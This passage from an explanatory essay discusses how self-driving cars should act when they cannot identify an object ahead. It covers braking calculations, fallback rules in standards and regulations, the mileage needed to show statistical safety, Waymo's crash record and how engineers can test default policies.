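Suppose the trigger is that something occupies the lane and the classifier has not settled on one class for three cycles. Three cycles take 0.3 seconds, which leaves the car 36.4 m from the shape when it starts to brake. Braking at 2 m/s² takes 36 m, so the car stops only 0.4 m short. If the trigger required ten cycles, the car would have 28 m left and the same stop would end 8 m beyond the shape. The designer therefore has to choose the trigger and the braking rate together.

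Braking at 2.5 m/s², the car stops 7.6 m short of the shape. The vehicle from the earlier braking example, again following 8 m behind, never gets closer than about 3 m. Two seconds into the stop, the car is travelling at 7 m/s, the shape is about 17 m ahead, and the sensors have had 20 more cycles to identify it. If the shape turns out to be steam, the car releases the brakes and has lost very little time.

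This default is not always available. If the following vehicle were only 4 m behind, it would hit the car at a closing speed of about 2.4 m/s. The next option could be to move into another lane, if there is positive sensor evidence that the lane is clear. Without that evidence, the car should probably brake anyway, because a rear-end collision at that speed is likely to do less harm than hitting a person at 12 m/s. The last option on the list must not depend on any of the missing information.

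Once the car has stopped, it can resume if its sensors identify the shape as harmless, or if it can pass slowly with enough room. It can use a remote agent's answer as part of the evidence, but it cannot resume just because it has waited. If the car has touched the shape, it should stay still until it has located everyone nearby.

The fleet limit matters when, for example, a storm scatters debris across a district and dozens of cars stop within minutes. The limit has to apply to cars that have not yet arrived, so once ten cars are waiting for the same reason, the operator could stop sending others into the district. Telling an eleventh car to drive on wouldn't work, because that car has no more information than the first ten.

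The records should include the sensor data, the reason for the trigger, the car's action, where it stopped and what the shape turned out to be. Somebody has to check independently what the shape was, because the classifier's later guess may be wrong too. Enough records of harmless shapes would justify changing the policy from stopping to slowing.

### Fallbacks and evidence in standards and law

Some rules require a fallback, some require evidence that the system is safe, and some require both.

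| Text | Action required | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | No particular fallback | That the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | No particular fallback | A safety case for the whole system, including its response to faults |
| UN Regulation 157 | A minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not take over | Set tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis |
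| UN Regulation 185 (2026) | Fallback to a mitigated risk condition | A safety case, a safety management system and monitoring on the road |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A minimal risk manoeuvre | Tests, an audit and a demonstration that the system poses no unreasonable risk |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A safe response if a person in the car fails to take over when asked | That the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally |
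| California's 2026 rules | A reply to emergency crews, and directions to cars to leave emergency zones | A description of the safety case |

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, in which a system falls short although nothing in it has broken, like those in NHTSA's letter about emergency scenes. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A horse-drawn cart that the software mistakes for a van is an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody finds it. The developer has to search for such scenarios and argue that few remain. A default policy can limit the harm from those the developer misses, but only if its trigger works in scenes that nobody foresaw.

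UL 4600 is an American standard for safety cases, and Koopman led its drafting. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard sets no pass mark for driving, but it requires the company to track indicators that would show its argument is wrong. For the unidentified shape, one indicator could be how often the vehicle behind comes within a metre of the braking car.

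UN Regulation 157 contains the most explicit default. It covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane but may ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping at that rate from 130 km/h, the highest speed the rule allows, takes about 163 m.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted two newer regulations that also cover driverless vehicles. Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and a global technical regulation is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE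 adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The January draft relied on a safety case and set no single performance figure, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley. Amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, specify the fallback and require camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If the car had failed to identify a shape, those images could show what it was.

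The EU regulation also says that a car may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. The British Act sets a broader standard. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it leaves most technical detail to later regulations.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles is flexible about the evidence. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* acknowledges that no single overarching safety standard exists. Companies must explain which standards and methods they used and how their evidence supports the safety case, but they don't have to submit all of that evidence. The department can therefore examine the argument for a default policy without seeing every test behind it.

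None of these texts sets a figure for how uncertain a collision probability must be before the car has to stop using it, so the company chooses that threshold.

### Two minutes to clear an emergency zone

California's rules are more specific about emergency crews. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer crews' calls within 30 seconds, and that officials can send a company an electronic message telling it to keep its cars out of an area. Companies must also tell crews how to remove a vehicle from the road, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

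CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that the cars must have left the area within two minutes of the message, whereas California DMV describes a duty to direct the fleet to leave or avoid the area within that time, which is much easier. A car with an unidentified object in front of it may be unable to leave, and one that has just hit somebody should not try to. The policy has to rank its instructions so that a direction to leave does not override the condition for resuming after a collision.

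The state has also narrowed what companies report during testing. They used to report every takeover by a test driver, but now report one only if a malfunction or degradation prevented the system from driving reliably. The California DMV says the old reports gave no meaningful safety insights because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. But a driver may take over because the software can't identify a shape, even though nothing in the system has failed, and the new reports could leave out those takeovers.

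### Why 275 million miles?

A company can also point to its record on the road. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how long that record would have to be. Let *R* be the chance of driving one mile without a death and *C* the required confidence. The number of death-free miles is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *R* is 0.9999999891. With *C* at 0.95, *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death.

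One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes earlier estimates, which ran from 5 to 30 billion miles, for using a bell curve that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This problem does not affect the 275 million figure, because its formula does not use a bell curve.

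A stricter target takes even more driving. The EU regulation gives one death per ten million hours as an indicative criterion. Showing with 95% confidence that cars meet it would take about 750 million miles without a death, at an average speed of 25 mph.

California requires 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for light vehicles, along with a safety case, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. By the same formula, 50,000 miles without a death could rule out only death rates above about 5,500 times the human rate. These miles can reveal common faults, but regulators need other evidence to judge the risk of death before granting a permit.

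### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total was just over 220 million in March, according to Quartz (2026), so it probably passed 275 million in July. Reaching that distance does not complete the test, because Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

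The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark. If two cars collide and one person dies, national statistics count one death across the miles of both cars, but a company with a car in that crash counts the death against its own car's miles alone. If, for illustration, fatal crashes involved 1.5 vehicles on average, the comparable human rate would be 1.64 per 100 million miles, and the test would take 183 million miles. The national figure also includes rural roads and motorways, which differ from city streets.

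Waymo has far more evidence about injuries. The table compares its cars with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
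| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 88 | 169 | −48% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The result for front-to-rear collisions is the weakest and the most relevant to stopping by default. That category includes crashes in which another driver hit a stopped Waymo car, but the published table does not count them separately.

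Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its report, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which of the companies' reports described a crash that a person would have reported. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies did not publish their driverless mileage.

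Some harms do not appear in these figures. To match police data, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo car and hits a cyclist, the comparison omits that crash. It also omits cases where a Waymo car delays an ambulance or illegally passes a school bus, if nobody is hit. The comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

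The serious-injury count depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a case as unknown if it has not obtained the report in time. The count is only about three, so three more serious injuries would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%, which would still be large.

### From the average to one scene

Suppose a car meets a type of scene that it cannot interpret. The fleet's record does put an upper limit on how dangerous such scenes have been. Let *f* be how often they occur per mile, *p* the chance that one leads to a serious crash, and *r* the fleet's total rate of serious crashes per mile. These scenes can't cause more crashes than the total, so

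p ≤ r / f

Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper limit for *r* of about one per 35 million miles. The table shows the resulting limit on *p*.

| The scene occurs once every | Expected scenes so far | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 2,713 | 0.3% |
| 1 million miles | 271 | 3% |
| 10 million miles | 27 | 29% |
| 100 million miles | 3 | 100% |

The average is less informative about rarer scenes. For scenes that occur less often than once every 35 million miles, the limit is 100%, which is ignorance in the sense used here. The limit falls to one in 3,000 only if the scene occurs about every 12,000 miles, in which case the fleet would have encountered it more than 20,000 times. The operator would then have records of the scene itself and would not need the average.

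The limit also requires knowing *f*, which is difficult for a type of scene that the software fails to recognise. And it reflects whatever the cars did in those scenes. If they usually slowed down, the record does not show that carrying on would have been safe.

### When the software changes

The 271.3 million miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each version to compare. The average therefore describes a mixture of past versions rather than the current one that a passenger rides with.

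The question is again whether the cases are exchangeable. If an update changes only the colour of the passenger display, nearly all the old miles still count. If it replaces the model that predicts pedestrians, miles with few pedestrians may still be relevant, but the old pedestrian encounters are much weaker evidence, and no formula determines how much to discount them.

Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a new software version has a lower rate, using only that version's own miles, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without such a crash. At the spring 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, the whole fleet would take nearly four weeks to drive that far. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles, or about 16 months, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

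Crash counts and injury rates can also miss a fault that an update introduces. Waymo's September 2025 update led some cars to drive past stopped school buses, but Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the fault.

### The case for trusting the average

Waymo says it decides whether a new version is safe enough before release, using tests and a safety case, and then uses crash statistics to check whether that process works. If many versions have passed the same process and the fleet has kept a low injury rate, the next version to pass will probably be safe too. This is a reasonable argument from a track record, and it doesn't treat miles driven by older software as if the new version had driven them.

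If the cars' defaults often injured people, that should also show up in the total eventually. Waymo adds that waiting does harm. It cites modelling by RAND, the research organisation that published Kalra and Paddock's report. The modelling found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

Critics can accept all of this and still object to what the average leaves out. IIHS reports that its president, David Harkey, agrees that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale but says that the present data can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the UN rules as a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology. Kalra and Paddock had already concluded that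 test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence, and called for other test methods and regulations that change with the technology.

A fleet's average injury rate is poor evidence for an engineer choosing what a car should do when it can't identify an object ahead, because the average mixes a few such encounters with millions of ordinary miles. A fleet could halve the harm from its default policies without noticeably changing that rate. The average is still good evidence for a city deciding whether to admit the fleet.

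### Testing the default itself

Engineers can get more relevant evidence by creating the trigger on purpose. On a test track or in simulation, they can remove an object's label, block a sensor or delay a calculation, then record what the car does. The formula for death-free miles also works for these trials. If a default succeeds in all 299 independent trials, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. This is feasible because every trial starts with the trigger, whereas on the road the fleet might have to drive a million miles to encounter it once.

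The trials need to measure the harm the default causes as well as the harm it prevents. Chia (2025), in *Real-time recursive risk assessment for autonomous vehicles*, argues that hazard analysis during development usually concentrates on malfunctions and does not assess the car's safety actions on the road, which can create risks of their own. He proposes that the car calculate a risk score for its actions while driving. That score depends on what the camera detects, so it could miss a person under the car, as Cruise's software did. A test of the default after a collision should therefore include a dummy that the sensors cannot detect.

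The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If all 299 trials used foam shapes on a dry road with no traffic behind, they are weak evidence of how the car would treat a fallen cyclist in the rain with a lorry 5 m behind. Engineers can vary the object, the light, the road surface and the following traffic, and reserve some combinations for testing rather than development, as they would when testing a monitor.

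The fleet limit needs a separate test with many cars at once. A simulated power cut with 1,000 cars can show how many stop, how long they wait and whether an ambulance can get past. Engineers can then repeat the test with the mobile network switched off.
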